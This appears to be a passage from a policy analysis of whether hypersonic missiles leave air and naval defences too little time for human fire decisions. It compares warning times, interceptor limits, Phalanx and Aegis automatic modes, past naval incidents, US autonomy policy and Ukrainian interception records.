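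Constant speed is a harsh assumption. By the drag formula, a glider that is doing Mach 8 at 780 km would drop below Mach 5 after another 500 km. But the horizon is a generous assumption, because the radar may not detect the glider as soon as it has a line of sight. Wright and Tracy expect ground radars to detect gliders like this at "about 400 km or longer", and in a note they mention 500 km. At 400 km, the glider is 167 seconds away, which is under three minutes. (Drag would give back about 25 seconds of that.)

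No published figures say how long a battery takes to track and identify a glider, so the following allowances are assumptions:

- 20 seconds to form a stable track;
- 15 seconds to identify the object as hostile and assign an interceptor;
- 35 seconds between the interceptor's launch and the moment at which the glider would have hit the base.

The last allowance assumes an interception 30 km from the base. Wright and Tracy estimate the speed of the PAC-3 MSE, the most capable interceptor of the American Patriot system, at 1.8 km per second. The interceptor would need 17 seconds to fly 30 km, plus perhaps five or six to reach that speed. The glider would otherwise have needed another 12 or 13 seconds to reach the base from the interception point.

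These allowances total 70 seconds. The table shows the warning time left after subtracting them in several cases, rounded to the nearest five seconds.

| Missile, and where the radar first detects it | Warning time (seconds) | Left for a person (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Glider at Mach 8, at the horizon (780 km) | 325 | 255 |
| Glider at Mach 8, at 400 km | 165 | 95 |
| The same, but tracking and identification take 90 seconds | 165 | 40 |
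| Glider at Mach 10, at 400 km | 135 | 65 |
| Ballistic warhead from 2,000 km, at 400 km | 110 | 40 |
| Ordinary cruise missile at a height of 25 m, at the horizon (30 km) | 120 | 50 |

The radar's range matters most, because each additional 100 km adds about 40 seconds of warning against the Mach 8 glider, more than the total time allowed for tracking and identification.

A battery that relies on its own radar has more time against the Mach 8 glider than against either of the older missiles, because the ballistic warhead falls at about 4 km per second and the cruise missile appears on radar very late. But a ballistic warhead's path is more predictable than a glider's, so distant sensors can do much of the tracking and identification before the battery's radar detects the warhead. That might increase the time available against the warhead from 40 seconds to 75, which is still no more than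 the glider leaves.

Whether 95 seconds is enough depends on what the operator has to do. An operator with delegated authority, who only has to check that the track meets written conditions, might take ten seconds. Automatic fire would then make interception possible where the operator's delay would prevent it only if the radar first detected the glider between about 170 and 190 km away. If the operator has to consult a headquarters for three minutes, the delay would prevent interception for first detections between 170 and 600 km, including one at 400 km. Either automatic fire or pre-delegated authority would avoid that three-minute delay.

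A saturation attack is harder. If 12 missiles arrived together and one operator took ten seconds to approve each shot, the approvals would take two minutes, longer than the 95 seconds available. The operator could approve fire against the whole raid at once, which is still a human decision, though a much coarser one. The argument for automation is strongest here, but it depends more on the number of missiles than on their speed, and it applies at least as well to a dozen ordinary cruise missiles.

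The time budget also prevents the same battery from assessing its first shot and firing again. If the assessment takes ten seconds, the first interception would have to take place at least 45 seconds before impact, when the Mach 8 glider would still be about 100 km away. Patriot defends an area only a few tens of kilometres in radius, and a faster decision wouldn't extend its interceptors' reach, so the crew would have to fire two interceptors close together from the start.

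### Why a prompt shot can still miss

Wright and Tracy mainly examine whether existing interceptors can hit a regional glider at all, and most of the limits they find are unrelated to decision time.

The SM-3, which American warships carry, destroys its target by colliding with it. It works only above about 100 km because its infrared sensor would overheat in denser air. The larger interceptors that defend the United States have the same limit. A regional glider that has settled into its glide flies at 30 or 40 km, too low for either to intercept.

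THAAD, a land-based system for stopping ballistic warheads as they re-enter, can intercept at lower heights, but heating restricts it to those above about 40 km. Wright and Tracy calculate that gliders slower than about Mach 10 fly below that height. With the lower ballistic coefficient that Candler and Leyva calculated for the HTV-2 shape, gliders fly about 3 km higher and the threshold falls to around Mach 9. A glider with the reported speed of the DF-17 would still spend most or all of its glide too low for THAAD to reach.

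THAAD might intercept a glider earlier, as it falls back towards the atmosphere and before the air is thick enough for it to dodge. But THAAD's range is only about 200 km, so the battery would have to be almost directly under the missile's path. The defender is unlikely to know where that path will run if the launcher is mobile. Decoys also work at that height, because the air is too thin to slow them down and separate them from the glider.

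That leaves interceptors that steer with aerodynamic lift, such as Patriot's. These have to out-turn the target. An object of mass *m* that flies at speed *V* through air of density *ρ* can accelerate sideways at

$$a=\frac{C_L A\,\rho V^2}{2m}$$

where *C_L* is its lift coefficient and *A* a reference area. A standard rule of missile guidance is that the interceptor needs two to three times the sideways acceleration of its target to hit it reliably. At the meeting point both are in the same air, so the density cancels and the rule becomes a condition on speed:

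$$V_{int}\;\ge\;\sqrt{(2\text{ to }3)\;\frac{m_{int}}{m_{target}}\;\frac{(C_L A)_{target}}{(C_L A)_{int}}}\;\;V_{target}$$

Wright and Tracy estimate that a PAC-3 MSE has a mass of about 160 kg after burning its fuel, and they assume a 900 kg glider. At the same speed and angle to the airflow, the glider produces about twice the interceptor's lift but has nearly six times the mass to push sideways. The square root gives a required interceptor speed of 0.8 to 1.2 times the glider's, so the interceptor has to be about as fast as the glider. At 1.8 km per second, or Mach 6, it should handle only gliders flying below about Mach 6 when it meets them.

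A glider's speed in the dive matters most here, and it is lower than the speeds in the headlines. Wright and Tracy find that a glider has to start its dive at about Mach 10 to stay above Mach 6 for most of the way down. To still be at that speed after gliding 1,000 km, it would have to start the glide at Mach 13. A glider that starts at Mach 10, the top of the range reported for the DF-17, slows to about Mach 8 after 500 km and Mach 5 after 980 km. The Mach 8 glider in the time budget is therefore within the PAC-3 MSE's abilities, at least in theory.

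The estimate is rough. If the range from 0.8 to 1.2 is taken at face value, the limit could be anywhere from Mach 5 to Mach 7.5. The interceptor's speed is inferred from reports of its range, and Wright and Tracy assume that it keeps its top speed throughout, which favours the interceptor. They also modelled a wedge-shaped glider, and a conical one would probably turn less well. A lower ballistic coefficient would help the defender here, since the glider would slow down more in the dive. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD’s Ability to Defend Against a Hypersonic Missile Attack* (2026) is classified in full.

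If the limit is anywhere near right, a Patriot crew with a decent radar has time to approve a shot at a regional glider that dives at Mach 6 or less. But the interceptor will probably miss a glider that stays well above Mach 6, even if a computer fires at the first possible instant. Firing earlier may reduce the chance of a hit, since the interceptor then meets the glider higher up, before the dive has slowed it.

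### The same problem from a ballistic missile

An attacker without gliders could instead use a ballistic missile carrying a manoeuvring re-entry vehicle, a technology that the Union of Concerned Scientists dates to the 1960s. Wright and Tracy remark that such a vehicle might count as a glider that re-enters the atmosphere late. To compare the two fairly, they assume in their main calculation that both are the same 700 kg vehicle flown on different paths.

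A glider that ends its glide at Mach 5 takes 20 percent longer to travel 1,000 km than a manoeuvring warhead launched on a ballistic missile at 30 degrees, and about 30 percent longer to travel 2,000 to 3,000 km. The warhead also keeps more of its speed because it spends less of the flight in the atmosphere, so it is more likely to stay above Mach 6 as it descends. It can shift its aim point by hundreds of kilometres during re-entry and, like a glider, it can dodge a terminal interceptor. Wright and Tracy cite a Congressional Budget Office estimate that gliders could cost a third more than ballistic missiles of the same range carrying manoeuvring warheads.

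The glider has some advantages over the ballistic missile. It flies too low for the SM-3 to intercept, while a ballistic missile must pass through the altitudes where the SM-3 and THAAD work unless its trajectory is very flat. The glider can also turn in mid-flight. At longer ranges it needs a smaller rocket, provided it doesn't have to arrive fast enough to beat terminal defences. At 3,000 km, a ballistic missile carrying a manoeuvring warhead of the same mass would be about 50% heavier.

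None of these advantages gives the crew at the base less time. If they detected a manoeuvring ballistic warhead at 400 km and it came in at 4 km per second, they would have well under two minutes before impact, compared with nearly three for the Mach 8 glider. Any argument that the glider makes automatic fire necessary should therefore have applied to the ballistic warhead first. Ukraine's Patriot crews have faced a missile of that kind, Russia's Kinzhal, in combat.

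### Where more time could come from

**Forward radars** are the most conventional remedy. A second radar 300 km further out along the glider's path adds about two minutes at Mach 8, which more than doubles the 95 seconds, provided the radar can pass its data to the battery. According to the online supplement to Wright and Tracy's paper, an animation by the US Missile Defense Agency shows the same approach at sea. Ships stationed around an aircraft carrier detect the glider, and an interceptor launches before the radar nearest the carrier has detected anything.

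The attacker could try to steer the glider around the forward radar, but turning would use up much of its speed and range. Wright and Tracy work through a glider at Mach 10 that drops 5 km into thicker air, turns by 30 degrees and then turns back to its original heading. The first turn takes 235 km and the second 140 km, and together they reduce its speed from 3 to 1.9 km per second. The total distance it can glide before slowing to Mach 5 falls from 985 km to 565 km, and it moves sideways by only about 100 km. That shift would make little difference to a radar that can detect the glider at 400 km, so the attacker would do better to destroy the radar.

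**Tracking satellites** could follow the glider for most of its flight. The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Missile Defense* (2025) describes three American efforts. The Space Development Agency is building a constellation in low orbit with wide fields of view, meant to cue the Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor (HBTSS). HBTSS covers a smaller area with more sensitive instruments and could supply data good enough to guide an interceptor. The Space Force is developing a third set of satellites in medium orbit to improve coverage of low latitudes and help maintain tracks. In March 2025 the Missile Defense Agency and the Navy used HBTSS data to detect and track a manoeuvring hypersonic target and to carry out a simulated engagement. The test did not require an interceptor to hit the target, so it is better evidence of the sensor's performance than of the defence's.

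Most of the tracking satellites were not yet in orbit in the spring of 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Extra $475 Million Puts Hypersonic Interceptor Program Back on Track* reported in April that one manufacturer, L3Harris, had four in orbit and 52 more in development, and that the goal was 158 in all. The separate programme to replace the older early-warning satellites in high orbit was also late. Albon's *Space Force's first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025) reported that its first launch had slipped to 2026.

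The data also have to reach a battery that can use them. A general told reporters that the first large tests of Golden Dome, the planned US national missile shield, were meant to validate software and the links from sensors to shooters (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026).

Experts disagree about how much the satellites matter. Tom Karako, who directs the missile defence project at CSIS, presented CSIS's report *Complex Air Defense* in 2022. He called space sensors the most important single part of a defence against hypersonic weapons, but added that forward radars could help a lot even without them. Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, which build missile defences, co-sponsored the report. Wright and Tracy think ground radars can already detect regional gliders early enough for the existing interceptors, and that better interceptors should come first.

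For a Patriot battery, the time budget supports Wright and Tracy. Satellite data could shorten the 35 seconds for tracking and identification and give the crew time to prepare, but the PAC-3 MSE would still reach only a few tens of kilometres and fail to stop a glider that dives too fast. Satellite data matters much more for a longer-range interceptor.

The **Glide Phase Interceptor** (GPI) is supposed to have that reach. The United States and Japan are developing it to hit gliders before they dive. Naval News' *U.S.-Japan GPI Workshare Revealed* describes a three-stage rocket with a kill vehicle on top, to be launched from Aegis destroyers. Protecting a land base would therefore depend on having a ship in the right place.

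The interceptor's delivery date has changed several times. At the 2022 CSIS event, Sayler said that the Missile Defense Agency expected some capability by the middle or late 2020s. Congress later required a first operational capability by the end of 2029 and a full one by the end of 2032. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Boosts Funds for Hypersonic Interceptor to $1.3 Billion* (2026) reported that cuts then delayed the programme by about three years. Delivery slipped to 2035. In April 2026 the agency's director told Congress that an extra $475 million had brought it forward to 2031, which would still miss the 2029 deadline. Northrop Grumman, the American contractor, was still planning flight tests to reduce risk and aimed to reach its preliminary design review by 2028, according to EDR Magazine's *Northrop Grumman awarded Glide Phase Interceptor development modification contract* (2026).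 Three years from that review to delivery looks optimistic for a missile that has to be much faster than today's terminal interceptors and survive the heat.

Intercepting the glider farther away also leaves less time to decide. Suppose that a ship near the base fires a GPI that averages 3 km per second (an assumption, since its speed is not public) and meets the Mach 8 glider 200 km from the base. The interceptor takes 67 seconds to get there, and the glider would have hit the base 83 seconds later, so the ship must fire 150 seconds before impact. If a radar near the base first detects the glider at 400 km, only 17 seconds remain to track it, identify it and decide to fire. Tracking and identification alone take 35 seconds, so an automatic system would also fire too late.

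With satellite tracking from 1,000 km out, the warning time is about 415 seconds, and a person would have almost four minutes to decide whether to fire the GPI. If it missed, 83 seconds would remain before impact. A Patriot battery at the base has to fire 35 seconds before impact, so its crew would have about 48 seconds to assess the miss and shoot. Removing the person from the decision would not bring a comparable gain, because without satellite tracking the GPI has no track to fire at.

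### Uncertainty about the target

A serious objection to this way of counting is that the time budget starts when a radar detects a missile on its way to a known base, but for much of the flight nobody knows which base it is. As with an intercontinental glider, a launch warning doesn't reveal the target, and the Congressional Research Service adds that directing interceptors at the glider would also be harder for the defender. A commander who has known about a launch for ten minutes but the target for only two has, in a sense, had only two minutes to decide.

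RAND's *U.S.-Russia-China Cooperation Could Hinder the Proliferation of Hypersonic Missiles* (2017), the press release for the study by Speier and his colleagues, warns that the missiles "compress the timelines for a response by a nation under attack" and that countries that fear them could put their forces on hair-trigger alert. Speier said that the spread of the missiles would give nations "an incentive to become trigger-happy".

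How much this matters depends on the decision. A Patriot crew doesn't need to know the target ten minutes ahead, because it defends a small area and has to fire only if the glider is heading there. Until the glider is on course for a particular target, the crew loses little by waiting, since its interceptors couldn't reach the glider anyway.

Taking shelter is even easier. If a glider could reach any of five bases, all five can sound the alarm, and at the four that aren't attacked, this will only have interrupted work.

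The objection is much stronger for a commander who has to allocate a few long-range interceptors. With GPIs on two ships, the commander may have to choose which ship fires, and when, while the glider can still turn away from both. A ballistic warhead, even one that can steer at the end, keeps to a predictable path until it re-enters. Learning the glider's target late leaves less time for this decision, and a person would struggle to redo the allocation for several gliders every few seconds. Software is well suited to that work and could keep a current recommendation ready for the commander to approve, but the recommendation would still depend on a guess about the glider's next turn. Firing automatically on an early guess might waste an interceptor on a glider that then turns out of reach.

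A government that can't tell whether a glider is heading for an air base or the capital, or whether it carries a nuclear warhead, may also feel pressed to respond before it knows. RAND's warning about hair triggers is mainly about that pressure, which a Patriot battery that fires by itself does very little to relieve.

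## A missile attacking a ship, where machines already fire

Since about 1980, American warships have carried a gun that can detect an incoming missile, classify it as a threat and open fire without anyone approving the shot. The US Navy bought it to stop ordinary anti-ship missiles, which skim the sea and so appear on a ship's radar very late. A hypersonic missile flies much higher, so the ship will usually have more time to respond.

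### Three missiles and one radar

Suppose three kinds of missile attack a ship whose radar is 20 metres above the sea. The first is subsonic and flies 5 metres above the water at 300 metres per second. The second flies at the same height at Mach 2.5, or 850 metres per second. The third cruises at a height of 30 km at Mach 6, or about 1,800 metres per second. By the square-root formula, the two low-flying missiles cross the radar horizon 28 km from the ship, and the Mach 6 missile crosses it 730 km away.

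The last column of the table shows how much time a person has left to decide if the crew and its software need ten seconds to form a track, identify the missile and assign an interceptor, and if the interceptor averages 1 km per second and meets the missile 5 km from the ship.

| Missile, and where the radar first detects it | Warning time (seconds) | Left for a person (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Subsonic skimmer, at the horizon (28 km) | 92 | 60 |
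| Mach 2.5 skimmer, at the horizon (28 km) | 32 | 11 |
| Mach 6 missile at 30 km, at the horizon (730 km) | 405 | 385 |
| The same, if the radar reaches only 400 km | 220 | 200 |

The fastest missile leaves the ship the most time to respond, because it is six times as fast as the subsonic skimmer but can be detected from 26 times as far away.

An operator who needs ten seconds to approve a shot has just enough time to stop one Mach 2.5 sea-skimming missile. If two arrive together and each needs its own approval, the second approval comes too late. Automatic fire saves the interception that the operator would lose, even though these missiles are slower than hypersonic ones. In the 1980s, the Soviet Navy already had sea-skimming missiles that could fly at more than twice the speed of sound.

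The Mach 6 missile gives the ship more warning than the skimmers do only if radar detects it early. If the radar first detects it less than about 165 km away, the ship has less warning than it would have of the subsonic skimmer. At less than about 58 km, it has less than it would have of the Mach 2.5 skimmer. Jamming could delay detection that much, and so could a radar that was concentrating on the horizon while the missile approached from high above. The skimmers' warning times are optimistic too, because radar reflections from waves can hide a small missile for some time after it crosses the horizon.

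### What a scramjet missile can do

The 30 km in the example is probably too high for the hypersonic cruise missiles that countries are building now. Wright and Tracy (2025), in *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles*, based their model of such weapons on the X-51A, an experimental American vehicle that flew between 2010 and 2013. On its last flight, a rocket took less than 30 seconds to push it to Mach 4.9 at an altitude of about 19 km. Its scramjet then burned 120 kg of jet fuel in three and a half minutes, keeping it at about Mach 5.

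A scramjet takes its oxygen from the air, so it can't fly where the air is too thin. The X-51A flew at a dynamic pressure of at least 105 kilopascals. Dynamic pressure is

$$q=\tfrac{1}{2}\rho v^2$$

where *ρ* is the density of the air and *v* is the speed. A missile that keeps to the same dynamic pressure at Mach 6 has to fly at about 22 km. The ship's horizon for it is then about 630 km instead of 730, and the warning time is just under six minutes.

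A scramjet's fuel limits its speed. Its thrust falls as the vehicle goes faster, and Wright and Tracy put the maximum speed with jet fuel at Mach 7 to 8. Hydrogen would allow higher speeds, but it is bulky and hard to store on a weapon.

Russia's Zircon is the hypersonic cruise missile that matters most to ships. Surface ships, submarines and ground launchers can all fire it, and Russia may first have used it in Ukraine in early 2024. It reportedly flies about 400 km at Mach 5 to 6. A flight of that length lasts about four minutes, so a ship can't have six minutes' warning. A ship whose radar reached 400 km could detect the missile once it had climbed above about 9 km, soon after launch, and would have nearly the whole flight as warning. A longer-range version would give more warning, up to the limit of the ship's radar.

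Drag in the dense lower atmosphere slows the missile as it dives at the ship. Its Mach number would fall even at a constant speed, because sound travels faster in the warmer air at sea level, where 1.8 km per second is about Mach 5.3. If the missile averaged 1.3 km per second instead of 1.8 over the last 30 km, the crew would gain only about six seconds.

Slowing matters more for the interceptor. Wright and Tracy estimate that a weapon has to begin its dive at Mach 9 to 10 to evade Patriot's PAC-3 MSE, and no missile with a jet-fuelled scramjet can reach that speed. They conclude that current terminal defences could intercept such missiles. Ships mostly rely on other interceptors, so this result applies to them only roughly. Wright and Tracy also find that these missiles can manoeuvre better than gliders while cruising but less well than supersonic cruise missiles.

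An attacker might try to combine hypersonic speed with a low final approach. At Mach 6 just above the sea, the dynamic pressure would be about 24 times that on the X-51A, so the missile would have to slow down a lot first. If it came down to 5 metres at Mach 2.5, the ship would have 32 seconds from when it appeared over the horizon, the same as with the supersonic skimmer. The crew might have tracked it for minutes during its high cruise, lost it as it dropped below the horizon and then had to find it again. They would know an attack was coming but have only about 11 seconds to approve a shot, so it would be very useful to have set conditions for firing during the earlier minutes.

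### Sheffield, Stark and the automatic gun

The US Navy began looking for a last-ditch defence against missiles after missiles fired from Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat in 1967. The result was Phalanx, a six-barrelled 20 mm gun with search and tracking radars on the same mount. It entered service in 1980. Phalanx can carry out every step of an engagement by itself, including checking whether it has destroyed the target.

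The gun's effective range is only about 1.5 km. A subsonic missile covers that distance in five seconds and a Mach 2.5 missile in less than two. That is too little time for a person to usefully approve each burst, so the crew has to let the gun fire automatically if it is to work against a surprise attack.

The British destroyer HMS Sheffield had no such gun when an Argentine aircraft hit it with an Exocet, a subsonic sea-skimming missile, on 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War. The attack killed 20 people. Another destroyer, HMS Glasgow, had detected the attackers and broadcast a warning. But Sheffield was using its satellite link, which interfered with the equipment meant to detect the aircraft's radar, and the officer in charge of air defence was out of the operations room. The crew fired no weapons and launched no decoys.

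Sheffield's crew had too little time to respond to the missile, partly because they weren't ready for it. An automatic gun might have compensated for that, since it can fire even when operators are away from their posts. Faster approval to fire the weapons already on board would have helped much less, because the ship's Sea Dart missiles performed poorly against targets flying so low over the sea.

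In response, the Royal Navy equipped the carrier HMS Illustrious with Phalanx guns, which made a late response possible, and helicopters carrying search radars, which could allow an earlier one, before it sailed for the South Atlantic that August. A radar 3 km up has a horizon of about 235 km for a missile flying 5 metres above the sea, eight times that of the ship's own radar. For a missile travelling at 300 metres per second, that would increase the warning from a minute and a half to 13 minutes.

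The American frigate USS Stark had a Phalanx when an Iraqi aircraft hit it with two Exocets in the Persian Gulf on 17 May 1987, killing 37 sailors. The crew had known about the aircraft for well over half an hour and had tried to radio the pilot. But the United States was not at war with Iraq, and the crew did not expect an attack. They had left the Phalanx on standby, a mode in which it does not fire by itself.

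An automatic gun therefore moves the human decision to the moment somebody switches it to automatic, which may be hours before an attack. On Stark, the people responsible had plenty of time but misjudged the situation.

### Setting the conditions in advance

Phalanx checks whether an object is approaching, whether its speed lies between limits the crew has set, and whether it is on a course that could hit the ship. It does not check whether the object is friendly, so the crew has to keep friendly aircraft away or hold the gun's fire.

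Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, is much more complex. It connects a powerful radar to interceptors that can reach well beyond 100 km. Public accounts use different names for its modes, but they describe a range from manual to automatic. In the most manual setting, operators handle each engagement themselves. In intermediate settings, software does more, but a person still starts the engagement. In the most automatic setting, which crews call Auto-Special, Aegis fires at any track that meets conditions the crew has entered beforehand.

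Those conditions can include the track's speed, height, heading and distance, and whether it answers a friendly identification signal. For example, a captain could allow automatic fire only at objects from a particular direction that fly below 30 metres and faster than 250 metres per second. Crews can prepare several sets of conditions and activate the set that suits the danger. A ship in a crowded strait needs narrower conditions than one under attack in open ocean.

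While an automatic mode is active, operators watch the tracks and can order the system to hold fire. Aegis also has a switch that physically breaks the firing circuit. Against the Mach 2.5 skimmer, though, the operator would have about 11 seconds to notice a mistake before the last useful moment to fire, and probably less, because an automatic system would fire as soon as it could. People therefore have to exercise most of their judgement earlier, when they set the conditions for automatic fire and decide when to activate them.

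Mistakes have occurred in all of these modes. In 1991, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of decoy material released by the battleship USS Missouri, and several rounds hit Missouri. People approved the shots when the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes brought down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and when another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, brought down an American fighter in 2024.

### Seconds in the Red Sea

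From October 2023, the Houthi movement in Yemen attacked ships in the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden with drones, cruise missiles and anti-ship ballistic missiles, which nobody had used in combat before. Commander Jeremy Robertson, captain of the destroyer USS Carney, told reporters after a deployment of nearly eight months that his crew had only seconds to respond to the ballistic missiles, according to Task & Purpose.

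Those seconds are probably decision time, because the flights last longer. A ballistic missile fired over a short distance *R* at 45 degrees takes approximately

$$T\approx\sqrt{\frac{2R}{g}}$$

to arrive, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. (This ignores the air and the time the rocket burns.) The result is about 200 seconds for a ship 200 km from the launcher and 140 seconds for one 100 km away. Some of that goes on detecting the missile, confirming that it is real and working out whether it is heading for the destroyer, for a merchant ship or for empty sea. The interceptor's flight uses up more.

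Robertson said the speed of these missiles meant he had to have "100% confidence" in his tactical action officers, the watch teams and the ship's systems. A tactical action officer runs the ship's combat centre during a watch and has pre-delegated authority from the captain to fire in the ship's defence.

It is not public how often the ships used their automatic modes. The clearest case for Phalanx came on 30 January 2024, when a Houthi cruise missile got close to the destroyer USS Gravely. American officials cited in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) said the ship's Phalanx shot the missile down about a mile away. Tollast put the speed of such missiles at around 1,100 km per hour, almost exactly that of the subsonic skimmer in the table. At that speed, the missile was about five seconds from the ship when it was shot down.

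So the shortest margin in these accounts comes from an ordinary subsonic missile, and the gun that stopped it was of a type navies had automated decades earlier. One interception is weak evidence of how the gun would perform against several missiles at once. After the Gravely incident, the naval analyst Jan van Tol told Military Times (2024) that it remained to be seen how crews and systems would handle salvos if the Houthis managed to coordinate more complex attacks.

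The same report pointed out that a destroyer carries a limited number of interceptors and can't easily reload at sea, a problem that automation could make worse. If an automatic mode fires at every track that meets its conditions, an attacker who guesses the conditions can send cheap drones to use up the interceptors. A tactical action officer can decide to leave a slow drone to the guns. The automatic mode can be set to do the same, but only if somebody has foreseen the tactic.

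### What the American rules allow

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 exempts defences like these from senior review. To qualify, a system must be "operator-supervised", select only "materiel targets" and provide "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" for "installations with personnel" or "platforms with onboard personnel".

In both cases the defence may be "networked", so the weapon protecting an installation does not have to be located there, and a destroyer could fire to protect a carrier. A separate clause extends the exemption to the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, with no reference to time-critical or saturation attacks.

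The exemption is narrower than a general permission to fire automatically. Officials must document that a system qualifies before formal development begins and again before the system enters service. The system must also complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intends. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input.

The senior officials can still approve a weapon outside the exemption, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive their review in cases of "urgent military need". But a former official whose office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that many people in the Pentagon had believed autonomous weapons were prohibited.

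The wording dates from January 2023, and the Congressional Research Service still listed that version as the latest in March 2026. Congress has meanwhile required the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, and to report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers.

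The directive may yet change more substantially. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to update it by 3 September 2026, with annual reviews after that. The update is supposed to make AI adoption deliberate and consistent with the chain of command. The memorandum does not mention ship defence or call for a wider exemption. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December, so the 2023 terms are the latest publicly available.

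Congress might also turn parts of the policy into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, described a draft from the Senate Armed Services Committee that would codify the existing review process. The draft would also require human supervision, a way to intervene in or end an engagement, records of how a system selected its targets, and a database of failures and near misses. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and in the summer of 2026 it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate's language.

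Phalanx and Aegis already have operators who can stop them, so the requirement for supervision would probably change little on a ship. The records and the database might matter more, because outsiders currently have very little evidence of how reliable automatic defence is. A record of near misses would help them judge it.

### From a ship to a region

Automatic fire is acceptable on a ship partly because the decision is simple. Very few things fly straight at a warship at 300 metres per second, 5 metres above the water. If the system fires at the wrong object, that object is usually a machine, and a gun with a range of a mile or two can do only limited damage. The crew can also keep friendly aircraft out of such a small area and switch the gun off when a helicopter has to land.

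These advantages shrink quickly as the defended area grows. A circle with a radius of 400 km has 40,000 times the area of one with a radius of 2 km and, at the same density of air traffic, contains 40,000 times as many friendly aircraft that the system could shoot down by mistake. Aegis in automatic mode already has some of this problem, since its interceptors reach far beyond the area a crew can keep clear.

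The most useful test when defending a ship is whether an object is heading towards it. This test is also weaker when defending a region, because a region contains hundreds of things worth defending and almost any aircraft flying over it is heading towards one of them. The defence must therefore rely more on speed, height, identification signals and flight plans, and the people who supervise it may be far away, with no view of the sky.

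An air base or a fortified island is more like the ship than the region, because it has a known position and a command that can control the airspace around it. It is unclear whether the exemption could cover a whole country, because the directive does not define "local" and a city is not obviously an "installation".

Automatic fire over a large area is in one respect better suited to hypersonic missiles than to slower ones, because a rule that covers only objects flying faster than Mach 5 and above 20 km would exclude nearly all friendly aircraft. The rule would still have to allow for friendly missiles and objects falling from orbit. But a ship's crew that detects a hypersonic missile reasonably early has more than three minutes to decide. Sea-skimming missiles, which leave only seconds, fly at speeds that friendly aircraft can also reach, so a regional defence that fired at them automatically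 would need another way to distinguish them from those aircraft.

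## The record in combat: Ukraine and the wars with Iran

Since 2022, Russia and Iran have fired well over two thousand ballistic missiles at countries with modern interceptors, and both have described some of their missiles as hypersonic. These attacks are the best available evidence on whether slow human decisions let missiles through. But hardly any of the missiles were gliders, and none of the defending governments appears to have published how long its crews took to fire.

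### What Russia and Iran fired

The Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile derived from the Iskander, gave hypersonic weapons much of their reputation in Ukraine. Missile Matters' *What Happened to Ukraine's Ballistic Missile Defense?*, by the analyst Fabian Hoffmann, puts its range at 1,500 to 2,000 km, compared with an official 500 km for the ground-launched Iskander-M. Both missiles fly something close to a ballistic arc and can swerve near the end. Experts disagree about how well. Hoffmann credits both with aggressive final manoeuvres, while Van Wuytswinkel and Anderson, in *An Operator's View on the Hypersonic Threat*, think the Kinzhal can manoeuvre very little and is therefore not a full test of defences against hypersonic weapons. (They are officers at a NATO air-power centre, and Van Wuytswinkel served for years in Dutch Patriot units.)

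Russia began regularly using its Zircon hypersonic cruise missile in February 2026, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026), a German political foundation that publishes a monthly monitor of the air war.

Oreshnik is an intermediate-range ballistic missile developed from the older RS-26. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation lists three strikes on Ukraine, in November 2024, January 2026 and May 2026. Ukrainian military intelligence said that the missile in the first strike took 15 minutes to fly about 800 km to Dnipro. A missile on an efficient path would cover that distance in about seven minutes, so this one must have flown a very high arc. Faster decisions would not have made up for Ukraine's lack of an interceptor designed for missiles of that class.

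Iran unveiled the Fattah-1 in June 2023 and called it hypersonic. It is a solid-fuel ballistic missile with a manoeuvring re-entry vehicle. A billboard in Tehran read "400 seconds to Tel Aviv". An ordinary ballistic missile fired from western Iran, about 1,100 km from Tel Aviv, takes roughly eight minutes plus part of its rocket's burn time, so even a 400-second flight would save only a minute or two.

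The Fattah-2, which Iran unveiled that November and presents as a glide vehicle, is the only missile in these wars that might be one. The Cove, an Australian Army website, says the missile troubled Israeli defences and the American THAAD system in March 2026, but also that its performance is contested and there is little transparent data on how often defenders stopped it. The evidence on its combat performance is therefore weaker than for the other missiles.

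### Patriot crews against the Kinzhal

On the night of 4 May 2023, a Ukrainian Patriot crew shot down a Kinzhal over the Kyiv region. Defence Blog's *Ukraine says Patriot intercepted over 140 ballistic missiles* calls this the first confirmed combat kill of the missile, which Russia had presented as nearly impossible to stop.

UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet, reports that Ukrainian forces stopped all 16 ballistic missiles that Russia launched on the night of 16 May 2023. It also reports that the unit behind the first kill shot down ten Kinzhals on 2 January 2024. The figure of 16 ballistic missiles looks wrong, because the Air Force's tally at the time listed 18 missiles, of which six were Kinzhals and nine were ordinary cruise missiles.

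In August 2024, Ukraine's armed forces said they had intercepted 30 of 117 hypersonic missiles in the war so far, about a quarter. Van Wuytswinkel and Anderson advise readers to treat these figures with caution. If the total and the claims for the two big nights are both right, those nights accounted for more than half of the 30 interceptions. A crew with a loaded Patriot in the right place could apparently stop several Kinzhals in quick succession, but most Kinzhals hit places with no such crew, or the crew missed.

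Ukraine sounds sirens across the country when a MiG-31K, the main aircraft that carries the Kinzhal missile, takes off. The alarm can therefore start well before a launch, but many alarms sound without a launch following.

### A falling interception rate

Petro Ivaniuk, a Ukrainian researcher, compiled the longest series of figures, largely from Air Force statements. *Iskander* (2025), an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, uses his data up to October 2025. The data analyst Marcus Welsch provides figures for November 2025 in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XI* (Kyiv Dialogue, 2025) and for July 2026 in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (Welsch, 2026). For the autumn of 2026, The New Voice of Ukraine (2026), in *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months*, combines official interception figures with an outside estimate of launches.

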